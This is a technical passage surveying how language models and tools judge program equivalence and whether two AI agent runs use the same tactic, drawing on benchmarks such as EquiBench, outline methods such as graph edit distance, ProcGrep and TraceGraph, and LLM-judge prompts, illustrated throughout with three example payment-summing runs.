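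Showing that two programs *are* equivalent is harder, because there are always more inputs to try. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Suppose one could, and take any program $M$. Write a program $P$ that accepts a number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $M$ finishes within those steps and 0 otherwise. Let $Z$ be a program that always returns 0. $P$ and $Z$ are equivalent exactly when $M$ never finishes, so the algorithm could decide whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

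Proofs are still possible for many particular pairs, especially in a narrow domain. *Racer* (2026) describes a tool that checks GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each kernel symbolically with an independent implementation, a simple reference version, or the same kernel in another configuration. Its developers used it to find 82 distinct bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, in 23 libraries.

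A judge of agent runs rarely has such help. It usually doesn't have access to the code behind the endpoints, so even a proof about the agents' own code would depend on assumptions about what the services return. The judge has to reason from the text it is given, and researchers have measured how well language models reason this way about ordinary programs.

### EquiBench

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly. Each of the six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

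Automated tools produced the pairs. For C, a compiler analysis finds statements that have no effect. Removing those gives an equivalent program, while removing statements that have an effect gives an inequivalent one. For CUDA, a compiler rewrites one program in several ways, for example by reordering or splitting its loops, and the inequivalent pairs combine code from different programs. For assembly, a search tool looks for faster instruction sequences. Formal verification confirms the equivalent pairs, and failed tests identify the inequivalent ones. The Python programs come from programming contests, where two accepted solutions to the same problem count as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one count as inequivalent.

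The prompt defines "equivalent" for the model, and the definition changes with the category. The table gives the accuracy of 17 models in percent.

| What differs | Language | What must stay the same | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | Python | output for every valid input | 76.4 | 91.5 |
| Algorithm | Python | output for every valid input | 67.3 | 84.2 |
| Algorithm and variable names | Python | output for every valid input | 67.0 | 83.2 |
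| Instruction sequence | x86-64 | contents of specified output registers | 65.8 | 84.5 |
| Loop structure and memory use | CUDA | mathematical result, ignoring rounding | 52.4 | 62.3 |
| Removed statements | C | program state at all corresponding points | 47.9 | 68.8 |

Renaming was the easiest change, and adding it to a change of algorithm lowered the average by only 0.3 points. Restructured loops in CUDA were much harder. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs but rejected 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. Most of its CUDA errors were false splits, in the terms used for agent runs.

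The 90.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because the inequivalent CUDA pairs came from different programs and were probably easy to tell apart. Li, Wei and their colleagues also tested a smaller change, using an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly. In separate tests, they deleted each of two lines that make parallel threads wait for each other. If either line is missing, threads can read or overwrite data at the wrong moment. Both times o3-mini still called the programs equivalent, and it corrected itself only after a hint about the missing lines. The model often rejected harmless restructuring but here overlooked the loss of a single important line, and the same pattern would mislead a judge of runs A, B and C. One example can't show how common such oversights are.

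The November 2025 version of *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models. The best accuracies in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%. It found that models often relied on similarities in syntax instead of reasoning about what the programs do.

### Newer results

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a better guide to which changes are hard than to what current models can do. On short programs, some models now make almost no mistakes. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applies one to five small edits to Python functions. Some edits preserve what the function does, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and others change it, such as swapping plus and minus. Qwen3-235B was right 99.69% of the time about whether the original and edited versions were equivalent.

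Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly in 94.71% of cases, but when asked which edit had changed the function's behaviour, it chose correctly in only 54.44%. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 99.60% to 88.02% on equivalence and from 93.51% to 43.51% on naming the edit.

Programs that different people wrote independently are closer to runs A and B, and are harder for models to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. On Python pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly classified 80% of the equivalent pairs and 93% of the inequivalent ones. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it correctly accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of inequivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from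 5.5% to 33.3%.

The direction of the bias depends on the model. Mistral-7B accepted all the equivalent Python pairs but rejected only 2% of the inequivalent ones. In Mondal's *QuantumSemEval*, 13 models detected inequivalent quantum programs reliably but had much more trouble recognising equivalent ones.

Sun and colleagues also ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs, and its verdict changed between runs on 18% of them. They then studied 81 pairs that it got wrong at least twice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning fixed nine, and in another 17 the model's answer was defensible and the benchmark's label doubtful. In 21 of the 55 remaining errors, the model identified the general aim of both programs but missed a detail of the execution. In one such pair, both programs collect prime divisors, but only one program divides out each factor as it finds it. A judge that makes this kind of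 error is in effect comparing the programs' intent when the developer asked about their behaviour.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash fixed some of o4-mini's errors, but all three models disagreed with the label on 24 of the 81 pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong too.

Training can help a model judge whether two programs are equivalent. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) had one model write variants of Haskell programs and supply, for each, either a machine-checked proof that it was equivalent to the original or an input on which the outputs differed. A second model judged the pairs without seeing this evidence and trained on its own correct answers. Its accuracy on EquiBench rose by up to 13.3 percentage points.

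Ugare and Chandra let the judge explore the surrounding code but not run it. The judge had to decide whether two patches to a software project would pass and fail the same tests, a narrower question than full equivalence. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time. When the prompt required it to state what each patch does and trace each test before concluding, accuracy rose to 88.8%, but it took 2.8 times as many steps.

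Most of that gain came from recognising equivalent patches, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. The rate of false matches, which matters most for runs like C, fell only from 21.4% to 17.1%. On a separate random sample of 200 comparisons between an agent's patch and a known correct one, the same method reached 93.0% accuracy. A text-similarity score reached 73%, even with the cut-off that worked best on those examples.

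## Reducing a run to an outline of its procedure

A judge that reads two whole runs has to follow endpoints, loops and variables through many blocks of code. Some researchers instead reduce each run to a short outline of its procedure, then use ordinary code to compare the outlines. Like the step measures, this comparison gives the same score every time, but it can only use what the outlines kept.

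### Procedure nodes and graph edit distance

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, use outlines to find out why weak models benefit less than strong ones from a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A strong and a weak model attempt the same task with the same skill. A language model called the Abstractor then turns both runs into sequences of procedure nodes, one for each distinct step of the procedure. A node has three parts:

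$$v_i = (c_i^1, c_i^2, d_i)$$

The first part, $c_i^1$, is one of six fixed roles: SETUP (preparation), EXECUTE (the main action), VALIDATE (a check before committing), RECOVER (a response to failure), OUTPUT (saving a result) and OTHER. The second, $c_i^2$, is a short label that the Abstractor creates for the step, such as `formula_write_or_repair`. The third, $d_i$, holds the details, including the condition for completing the step and the code and results, which the Abstractor copies word for word from the run.

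Ordinary code then computes the graph edit distance (GED) between the two sequences. Because each outline is a simple chain, this works like edit distance on raw steps, except that replacing one node with another can cost less than a full point:

| Role | Label | Cost of replacing |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 |
| same | different | 0.50 |
| different | same | 0.75 |
| different | different | 1.00 |

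Inserting or deleting a node costs 1. GED is the cost of the cheapest alignment that keeps both sequences in order. For outlines with $m$ and $n$ nodes, Lan and colleagues divide it by the total number of nodes:

$$\widehat{\text{GED}} = \frac{\text{GED}}{m + n}$$

In their worked example, two outlines of five nodes each have a GED of 4.0, which gives a score of 0.40, a bigger difference than it sounds. Replacing a node adds at most 1 to the GED, whereas deleting it and inserting another adds 2, so the GED can't exceed the length of the longer outline. Two outlines of equal length therefore score at most 0.50, even if they have nothing in common.

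One number can't show where two runs differ, so another model, the diagnoser, also reads the details. It looks for five kinds of gap: a role that the weak model performed less often, a step done to a lower standard, an extra step that failed, a different order, and a skill that only the strong model loaded. It has to quote the code or output behind each gap. In one report, it found seven failed runs that had checked their spreadsheets superficially. One of them had only confirmed that the output file existed by listing it, while the strong model had printed the values row by row.

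A third model edits the skill to close these gaps. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate from 25.5% with the original skill to 48.5%. A method that used only the weak model's failures reached 36.5%, so the comparison with a strong run probably helped. But a shorter distance doesn't always mean a higher pass rate. With the original skill, GPT-5.4-mini's average distance to the strong model's runs fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but the model's pass rate also fell, from 48.0% to 39.5%.

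### Why both runs go through one pass

Lan and colleagues have the Abstractor outline the two runs together, because separate passes can give the same technique different labels. Suppose separate passes gave A and B four nodes each, with the same roles but no shared labels. The GED would then be 4 × 0.5 = 2, or 0.25 after division, even though both runs use the same tactic.

Labels drift in practice. *LabelMate* (2026) had three models label software issue reports with the same prompt. Together they produced an average of 8.14 labels per report, and they often chose different labels for the same report.

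A model that outlines two runs jointly might give one label to steps that merely look alike. Its labels also apply only to that pair, so comparing every pair among 100 runs would take 4,950 passes. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) avoids pair-specific labels by having a model read all the collected conversations, write one shared vocabulary, and label every turn from it.

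Another solution is to fix the list of labels in advance. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, did this for runs in which an agent serves customers of an online shop. Four separate model sessions first labelled a sample of runs freely and came up with 98 different labels. After several rounds of merging and revision, 24 remained. Two new sessions then applied this codebook to 32 other runs without seeing each other's work. One recorded 499 actions and the other 491, and 486 matched in both position and label:

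$$\frac{2 \times 486}{499 + 491} = 0.982$$

Separate passes can therefore be almost perfectly consistent if they share a codebook, but that doesn't show that the codebook makes the right distinctions. When the three authors replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap rose to 0.986. Both sessions also used Claude Opus 5, so they could have made the same mistakes.

Under the codebook, actions that differ only in endpoint or wording count as the same action, which is the right rule for A and B. But several calls can also count as one retrieval, so the outline can omit how many pages a run reads.

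### Outlines of runs A, B and C

Here is how an Abstractor might outline the three roommate runs on the twelve-transaction account:

| Role and label | Details of A | Details of B | Details of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETUP `find_roommates` | contact search | contact search | contact search |
| EXECUTE `read_payments` | all transactions, until a page is empty | received payments, up to the reported number of pages | all transactions, first page only |
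| EXECUTE `add_last_month` | filter and sum | filter and sum | filter and sum |
| OUTPUT `give_total` | $110 | $110 | $65 |

The distance uses only the first column, so all three runs are at distance 0 from each other. The outline correctly leaves out B's endpoint and loop, but it also leaves out the fact that C missed pages. The diagnoser could still find the missing pages in the details and report that C performed `read_payments` to a lower standard. A program that used only the distance would wrongly match C with the other two runs.

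An Abstractor could also write the outline in ways that preserve the difference:

| How the outline treats the missing pages | GED of A and C | Divided by number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One label, `read_payments`, for all runs | 0 | 0 |
| `read_all_pages` for A and B, `read_first_page` for C | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| An extra VALIDATE node in A and B for the check that no pages are left | 1 | 0.11 |

The distance between A and B is 0 in every row, so a test that required a distance of 0 would give the right verdicts with the second and third outlines. But it would also reject harmless changes of order. If a run read the payments before it looked up the roommates, its GED from A would be 2, which is more than any figure in the table, so a cut-off high enough to accept that run would also accept C.

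A graph of data dependencies would handle the change of order better. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) links each tool call to the data it used and produced, then aligns the graphs of several runs. In such a graph, the contact search and the payment requests are separate branches that meet at the sum, whichever came first. Lan and colleagues also record what each node uses and produces, but their distance measure ignores this information.

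Real outlines can be coarse. In the complete outline that Lan and colleagues print, one EXECUTE node covers writing and running a 3,131-character script. If an AppWorld agent wrote its code in one piece, a single node like this could contain the whole paging loop. The next node in Lan and colleagues' outline is a VALIDATE step, which recalculated the spreadsheet and reported no errors. That check could hardly have failed, because the tool's output shows that the file contained no formulas.

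### ProcGrep: merging frequent sequences

Counting can replace the Abstractor. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) introduces ProcGrep, a tool that adapts byte-pair encoding, a method for splitting text into tokens for language models. ProcGrep starts with each action as a separate unit and counts all adjacent pairs of units across a collection of runs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, then repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, if agents often run a test right after an edit, "edit, run test" becomes one unit.

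Merging shortens a run, but it never makes two different actions equal. If the endpoints for all transactions and for received payments are different actions before merging, the longer units that contain them will differ too. ProcGrep could match A with B only if an earlier stage had given the two endpoints the same name. It might separate A from C, because a unit for repeated page requests could appear in A's outline but not in C's. But it might then also separate A from a run of the same code on a smaller account.

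The same action can also serve different purposes. Annotators for *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) noted that a coding agent may open a file either to find a bug or to choose tests for its fix. The paper's method therefore uses handwritten rules that also consider whether the file is a test and whether the agent has already changed any code.

Oderinwale chose 192 units because the V-measure, a score for the quality of the vocabulary, peaked at that size. The V-measure is higher when each cluster contains only one kind of item and all items of that kind are in the same cluster. In the paper's charts, the kinds are the agents that produced the runs. Choosing the size this way therefore favours a vocabulary that distinguishes agents but may not distinguish tactics.

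ProcGrep then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often two agents use each unit. If $p$ and $q$ are the two agents' frequencies and $m$ is the average of the two, the divergence is:

$$H(m) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its actions more evenly. Oderinwale compared ten coding agents, using 278 to 499 runs of each. The closest pair, 0.25 apart, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model trained on its runs. Models from different generations of one family were 0.518 apart, and the same model in two scaffolds was 0.533 apart. A classifier using these habits correctly identified the agent behind an unseen run 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

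This is good evidence that agents have recognisable habits, but each divergence summarises hundreds of runs. Two agents with similar habits may use different tactics on a particular task, and one agent may use several.

### TraceGraph: merging similar states

Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGraph*, pool runs of the same task by five models and look for states that recur across them. A program describes each step by a set of keys, such as the tool, the type of command, the file, any error in the output, and whether the step came early, midway or late in the run. The similarity of two steps is a Jaccard overlap in which rare keys count more:

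$$\text{sim}(i, j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i \cap K_j} \text{idf}(k)}{\sum_{k \in K_i \cup K_j} \text{idf}(k)}$$

$K_i$ is the set of keys for step $i$, and $\text{idf}(k)$ is the weight of key $k$. TraceGraph links two steps if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours. It then divides the resulting graph into blocks that would each stay connected if any one step were removed. Each task has about 16 blocks, and a run becomes a path through them.

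Two annotators from the team checked 400 pairs of steps without knowing which model had produced them or whether the run had succeeded. They were to call two steps similar if both belonged to the same local subtask or phase of work, even if the text differed. Without the pairs they were unsure about, the results were:

| | Annotators: similar | Annotators: different | Share similar |
|---|---|---|---|
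| Same block | 162 | 29 | 84.8% |
| Different blocks | 72 | 107 | 40.2% |

If "same block" counts as a verdict of "similar", these figures give a kappa of about 0.45, though that value depends on drawing half the pairs from within blocks. The gap between the two shares was 89 percentage points for SWE-bench but only 25 for TerminalBench's command-line tasks.

The annotators also examined 100 places where a run crossed from one block to another. They saw at least a minor change of strategy or phase in 82 of them, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps. They then rated 50 blocks where successful runs concentrated and 50 where failed runs did. They saw productive progress in 34% of the blocks linked to success and 16% of those linked to failure, so a block's link with success is a weak guide to the quality of the work in it.

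These checks concern single steps and transitions, not whole tactics. In one pair that the annotators called similar, the agent viewed lines 1500–1550 of a file in one step and lines 500–600 in the other. TraceGraph had merged the two steps because the file name was the same. Requests for the first and third pages of a transaction list are similar in much the same way, so TraceGraph would probably merge those too, and A and C would then follow the same path. B's requests might end up in a different block, because the endpoint's name is one of the keys.

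### ProcGrep's case against language-model classifiers

Oderinwale argues that such outlines are more reliable than asking a language model to classify runs, and tested four models as judges:

| Judge | Cases | Mean kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 286 | 0.136 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o mini | 285 | 0.156 | 0.246 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87 | 0.128 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 0.123 | 0.000 |

The kappa figures show that the judges hardly agreed, but they weren't comparing runs. The prompt gave them a bug report, the correct patch and one agent's response. They had to score the response on four points, find the first step of its plan that departed from the patch, and classify the departure. Their disagreement is a reason for caution about that prompt and those 2024 models, but it doesn't show how well a judge can recognise a shared tactic.

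F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Here it measures how well one can predict whether a run passed by assuming it had the same outcome as the most similar run. This differs from recognising a tactic. On the four-transaction account, A, B and C all pass, so matching A with C predicts success as well as matching A with B does. A run could also use A's tactic and fail for an unrelated reason, such as a typing error in the final answer.

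Even taken at face value, the comparison doesn't clearly favour outlines. The best method without a judge, which measures the overlap of structural patterns, scored 0.347, far above three of the judges but slightly below GPT-4o. Random matching scored between 0.13 and 0.24.

In a second comparison, Oderinwale had ProcGrep and six language models search runs for patterns, such as a certain number of file reads or the absence of an action. The correct answers were ProcGrep's own matches, so its perfect score of 1.000 was guaranteed. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.278. The language models' low scores may still reflect a real weakness in exact counting, provided ProcGrep labels the actions correctly. ProcGrep is also faster, taking about a microsecond per decision compared with 0.66 seconds or more for the language models. A search of this kind is the sensible choice for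 a question like "Did the agent run a test before submitting?", but it can't determine whether two different endpoints serve the same purpose unless someone has specified this in advance.

Newer models agree much better when they label steps from a written codebook. In Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), *Annotrace*, two models agreed on 91% of labels, with a kappa of 0.82. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label passages from agent runs at several levels of detail, and also compared them with people:

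| Kappa between | 10 broad actions | 120 narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.69–0.86 | 0.59–0.76 |
| A person and a model | 0.66–0.79 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Two people | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The figures for pairs of models cover only passages that all three models picked out. Broad labels aren't always reliable either. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B and one person labelled the same 56 steps, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.11 for interaction with the outside world ("grounding") to 0.43 for retrieval.

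For narrow categories, the models agreed with each other far more than with people, and people hardly agreed among themselves. The free-text labels in Lan and colleagues' outlines are also narrow, and they determine whether the difference between two nodes with the same role counts as 0 or 0.5.

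## Asking a judge whether two runs use the same tactic

The designer of an outline has to guess which details will matter later. A judge that reads both runs in full can look for those details while it compares them. "Are these runs the same?" has several reasonable meanings, so the prompt has to specify what the judge sees, which differences it ignores, how detailed the comparison should be, whether it lists its findings before it decides, and what it returns.

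### Same outcome, same method, same kind of task

The judge that Bouchard and Chauhan used to predict success compares outcomes. It reads two customer-service transcripts, which include the arguments of each tool call but only shortened tool results. It doesn't see the hidden task instructions or the benchmark's reward. Bouchard and Chauhan instruct it to ignore extra lookups, retries, different clarifying questions and the order of the calls. If the agent made a change and later reversed it, only the end result counts. If neither run resolves the request, the two match only if they end in the same way, such as by refusing for the same reason. The judge returns true or false and a confidence between 0 and 1, with no explanation.

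Bouchard and Chauhan turn these verdicts into a Trajectory Equivalence Rate (TER), the share of $m$ other runs that the judge finds equivalent to a reference run $F$:

$$\text{TER}(F; \tilde{F}_1, \dots, \tilde{F}_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}[F \equiv \tilde{F}_j]$$

The term $\mathbb{I}[F \equiv \tilde{F}_j]$ is 1 if the judge labels the two runs equivalent and 0 otherwise. With A as the reference and B and C as the other runs, correct verdicts give a TER of 1 on the four-transaction account, where all three runs output $65, and 0.5 on the twelve-transaction account.

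They checked the judge on 1,365 pairs of runs from the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A pair counted as equivalent if both runs left the database in the correct state, and as different if only one did. When the judge called a pair equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs. A larger model from the same family gave the same verdict on 91% of the airline pairs (kappa 0.81).

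The check had to leave out pairs in which neither run reached the correct state, because the database test can't show whether two runs failed in the same way. Such pairs made up 46% of those the judge compared across the benchmark's three domains.

Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, used GPT-5.4 as a judge to test whether their training method, TraFL, makes solutions more varied. TraFL trains diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked words over several passes. The judge sees a maths or programming problem with two sets of 16 answers, each set from a different model. It lists the distinct approaches in each set, names the more varied set or declares a tie, then gives its confidence and a one-sentence reason.

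Under the judge's rules, two answers take different approaches only if their core methods differ, for example in the algorithm, data structure or proof strategy. Differences in wording, formatting or variable names don't count, and neither do minor bugs or different final answers when the method is the same.

On programming problems, with only correct answers included, the judge found TraFL's set more varied in 31.2% of comparisons and the original model's set in 19.3%. It called the rest ties. On maths problems, ties made up 82.5%. Ties may be common partly because the judge is instructed to prefer one when the difference is unclear. A statistical test shows that the preference for TraFL is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show that the judge counted the approaches correctly.

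In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) use a judge to match procedures in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The judge reads one task instruction and ten numbered runs, then picks the run that follows the procedure the task calls for. It must ignore the object and its destination and consider only the type of transformation, such as heating something and then putting it away. It returns only the chosen run's number, from 1 to 10.

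If a judge applied each set of rules correctly to the roommate runs, it would reach these verdicts:

| Rule | A and B | A and C, 4 transactions | A and C, 12 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same net outcome (Bouchard and Chauhan) | same | same | different |
| Same core method (Ahmadi and colleagues) | same | same | same |
| Same kind of task (Rashid and Kellis) | same | same | same |
| Same tactic, compared by behaviour | same | different | different |

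The second row is based on treating C's missing loop as a minor bug in A's method. None of the published rules would separate A from C on the small account, so a developer who worries about runs like C can't use one of these prompts as is.

### A prompt for tactics

Here is a short prompt that asks about tactics directly. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured how accurate its verdicts are.

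```
You will read a task, the documentation of the endpoints, and two runs, X and Y.
Decide whether X and Y use the same tactic: what a run obtains, in what necessary
order, under what checks, and how it combines the results.

The judge should compare what each run's code would do on any account, not only this one. It should ignore names, wording and layout, as well as the choice of endpoint or loop, unless that choice changes which relevant data the run uses, when the run stops, or what it alters. The judge should not assess whether the final answer is correct.

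1. List the parts that X and Y share, quoting a line from each run.
2. List the parts that differ. For each one, describe an account on which the
   difference would change the result or the side effects, or write "none".
3. Answer DIFFERENT if step 2 contains such an account, and SAME if every entry
   is "none". Answer UNSURE if the runs and the documentation don't settle it.
```

A judge that followed the prompt correctly would list the names, the endpoint and the stopping rule as differences between A and B. It would mark the endpoint "none", because A discards outgoing payments anyway. It would also mark the stopping rule "none" if the documentation confirms that the page count B uses covers the whole list, and the verdict would then be SAME.

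For A and C, the judge would find that A reads past the first page while C stops there. The two would get different totals for an account with a roommate's payment from last month on page two, so the verdict is DIFFERENT. The verdict doesn't depend on which account the runs encountered, because step 2 covers other accounts too. A developer can also test the answer to step 2 by building such an account and running both pieces of code on it.

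The lists come before the verdict because a language model writes its output in order, so its findings can influence the verdict only if it writes them first. If it explained the verdict afterwards, it could only justify a choice it had already made. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same order in a prompt for labelling an agent's shell commands, which tells the judge to write its reason first and let that decide the label.

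One weakness of the prompt is that, like program equivalence, it doesn't distinguish quicksort from mergesort. Anyone who wants to count these as separate tactics has to add a rule. Someone who wants to compare runs by intent would replace the line about "any account" with an instruction to treat slips in carrying out the same plan as harmless.

### Tests that need no human labels

Some errors come to light without anyone deciding which runs really match. Let $J(X, Y)$ be the judge's verdict on runs $X$ and $Y$, and let $\rho(X)$ be a copy of $X$ with its variables consistently renamed. The verdicts should satisfy three conditions:

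$$J(X, Y) = J(Y, X) \qquad J(X, \rho(X)) = \text{same} \qquad J(\rho(X), Y) = J(X, Y)$$

Under the first condition, swapping the order of the runs must not change the verdict. Suppose a judge that answers only "same" or "different" reads 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 12 of them. One of the two verdicts on each of those 12 pairs must be wrong, so at least 12 of the 200 verdicts, or 6%, are errors. The true error rate may be much higher, because the judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

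Ahmadi and colleagues randomise the order of the two sets. Over many comparisons, this keeps a judge's preference for the first position from favouring one model, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. A developer who acts on single verdicts can ask the judge in both orders and treat the result as "unsure" if the two verdicts differ.

*AgentLens: Production-Assessed Trajectory Reviews for Coding Agent Evaluation* (2026), a different paper from the *AGENTLENS* of Sahoo and colleagues, describes another way to reduce the effect of order. Its judge first receives a separate review of each coding run on the quality being compared, such as tool use, and bases its decision mainly on those reviews. This judge compares how good the runs are, but a tactic judge could also work from separate descriptions, as long as they describe the same step in the same terms.

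The second condition detects false splits. Only the names have changed, so any verdict of "different" is wrong. The program that makes the copy must avoid name clashes. For example, renaming `payments` to `page` in run A would clash with the page counter and break the loop. The program must also update any message in which the agent mentions a renamed variable, and leave the endpoints' names alone unless it changes the documentation to match.

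A renamed copy is an easy case, though, because the rest of the text is identical. The third condition is harder to meet. It requires that renaming the variables in A not change the verdict on A and B, which already differ in their endpoint and loop. A judge that relies partly on shared names could meet the second condition but not the third.

A judge that always answers "same" passes all three tests, so the developer also needs pairs of runs that certainly use different tactics. The developer can make one such pair by deleting the paging loop from A to produce C.

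### Finding household runs with the same procedure

Rashid and Kellis tested judges on a search problem with 336 ALFWorld runs and 118 queries, each a one-line instruction such as "Place a remote control on the sofa". Three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, ranked all the runs by similarity to each query.

A run counted as following the right procedure if its task was of the same type as the query. ALFWorld has six types: placing an object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. Types were assigned by rules from the task descriptions, and a human audit of 60 runs and 60 queries found no errors. Rashid and Kellis also used two stricter definitions. Under the first, the run also had to involve a different object from the query. Under the second, both the object and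 the receptacle (the place where the object goes) had to differ.

The table shows how often the top-ranked run was correct, in percent:

| What counts as correct | Chance | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gemini embedding | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, any object | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| Same type, different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Same type, different object and receptacle | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

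Rashid and Kellis conclude that the embedding models favour literal words over the structure of the task. But the Qwen model usually did find the right procedure, even though its score fell from 75.4% to 11.0%. The bottom row counts a run with the right procedure as a miss if it shares the query's object or receptacle, and 64.4% of the model's top results were runs of this kind. The model preferred runs that also shared the query's words, and the figures don't show how well it would do if no such runs were available.

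### What the judges added

Next, three judges each read the top ten runs for every query and picked one. Rashid and Kellis scored them under the "different object" definition, by the share of the recoverable gap that they closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{H_1' - H_1}{H_{10} - H_1}$$

$H_1$ is the share of queries for which a correct run ranked first before the judge's choice, and $H_1'$ is the share afterwards. $H_{10}$ is the share with a correct run anywhere in the top ten, which is the most that a judge could achieve. Converted into numbers of queries out of 118, with the share of the gap closed in brackets, the results were:

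| Candidates from | Correct before | Correct run in top ten | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21 | 75 | 44 (43%) | 58 (69%) | 46 (46%) |
| Gemini embedding | 18 | 84 | 48 (45%) | 68 (76%) | 47 (44%) |
| MiniLM | 11 | 67 | 44 (59%) | 53 (75%) | 38 (48%) |

Every judge improved every ranking, and GLM-5.2 seems clearly the best. But between 72% and 88% of the remaining misses were runs of the right type that involved the same object as the query. For the query with the remote control and the sofa, GLM-5.2 picked a run that put a remote control on an armchair. The prompt allows a different object but never requires one, so this pick was correct under its wording.

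If picks like this count as correct, the judges chose the right type of task for 107 to 111 of the 118 queries with the Qwen model's candidates, compared with 89 for the embedding model alone. With MiniLM's candidates they scored 98 to 100, up from 59, and with the Gemini model's candidates all three scored 108, up from 88. The judges still helped by this measure, but they were almost equally good, and most of GLM-5.2's lead came from choosing candidates with different objects more often.

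A much cruder method, re-sorting the ten candidates by how closely their task descriptions resembled the query's wording, closed 26% to 36% of the gap. On the 40 queries where Rashid and Kellis separated verbs from nouns, most of this gain came from verbs such as "heat". Each candidate's text opened with its task description, so a judge could have matched "heat" with "heat" without reading any of the steps.

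The judges' ranking also changed with the subject, so a good result on one kind of material is a poor reason to choose a judge for another. In a parallel test, the same three models had to match competition maths problems with disguised versions of the same problems. When the disguise was light, Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 58% to 63% of the gap and GLM-5.2 only 10% to 12%. When it was heavy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite led with 41% to 44%, and Haiku fell to 5% to 7%.

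The wording of the queries also mattered within the household tasks. With candidates from the two stronger embedding models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed about 62% of the gap on queries that people had paraphrased, but only 37% to 40% on queries written from a template. The two groups of queries came from different sources, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

In the maths test, reasoning step by step before answering roughly doubled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's gains on lightly disguised problems, but cut them from 44% to 23% and from 41% to 27% on heavily disguised ones. GLM-5.2 ran out of space mid-reasoning in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, and the software still extracted an answer from these. If a judge is asked for lists before a verdict, checking that each response is complete would catch such cases. The household test had no reasoning version, so it can't show whether such lists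 help a judge compare runs.

Three features of the household test limit what it shows about recognising tactics. First, the query is an instruction rather than a run, so the judge matches a task to a run and never compares two procedures. Second, "procedure" means one of six types of task, all of which the prompt names as examples. A, B and C would all count as the same at that level of detail. Third, the judge has to choose one run out of ten, so the test doesn't measure how often it accepts false matches. A judge that picks the best candidate every time might still accept several wrong ones if it had to answer yes or no for each.

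### Agreement with people

The 336 runs and 40 of the queries came from *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025). For that benchmark, GPT-5 scored each run's relevance to a query from 1 to 10, based on whether the run did the same job by the same procedure, and briefly justified the score. A run that scored 6 or more counted as relevant.

Krishnan chose a cut-off of 6 because higher cut-offs left some queries without any relevant run. A cut-off of 7 did this to 7.5% of the queries, and a cut-off of 10 to half of them. That is a practical reason for a search benchmark, but it isn't evidence that two procedures count as the same from a score of 6 upwards.

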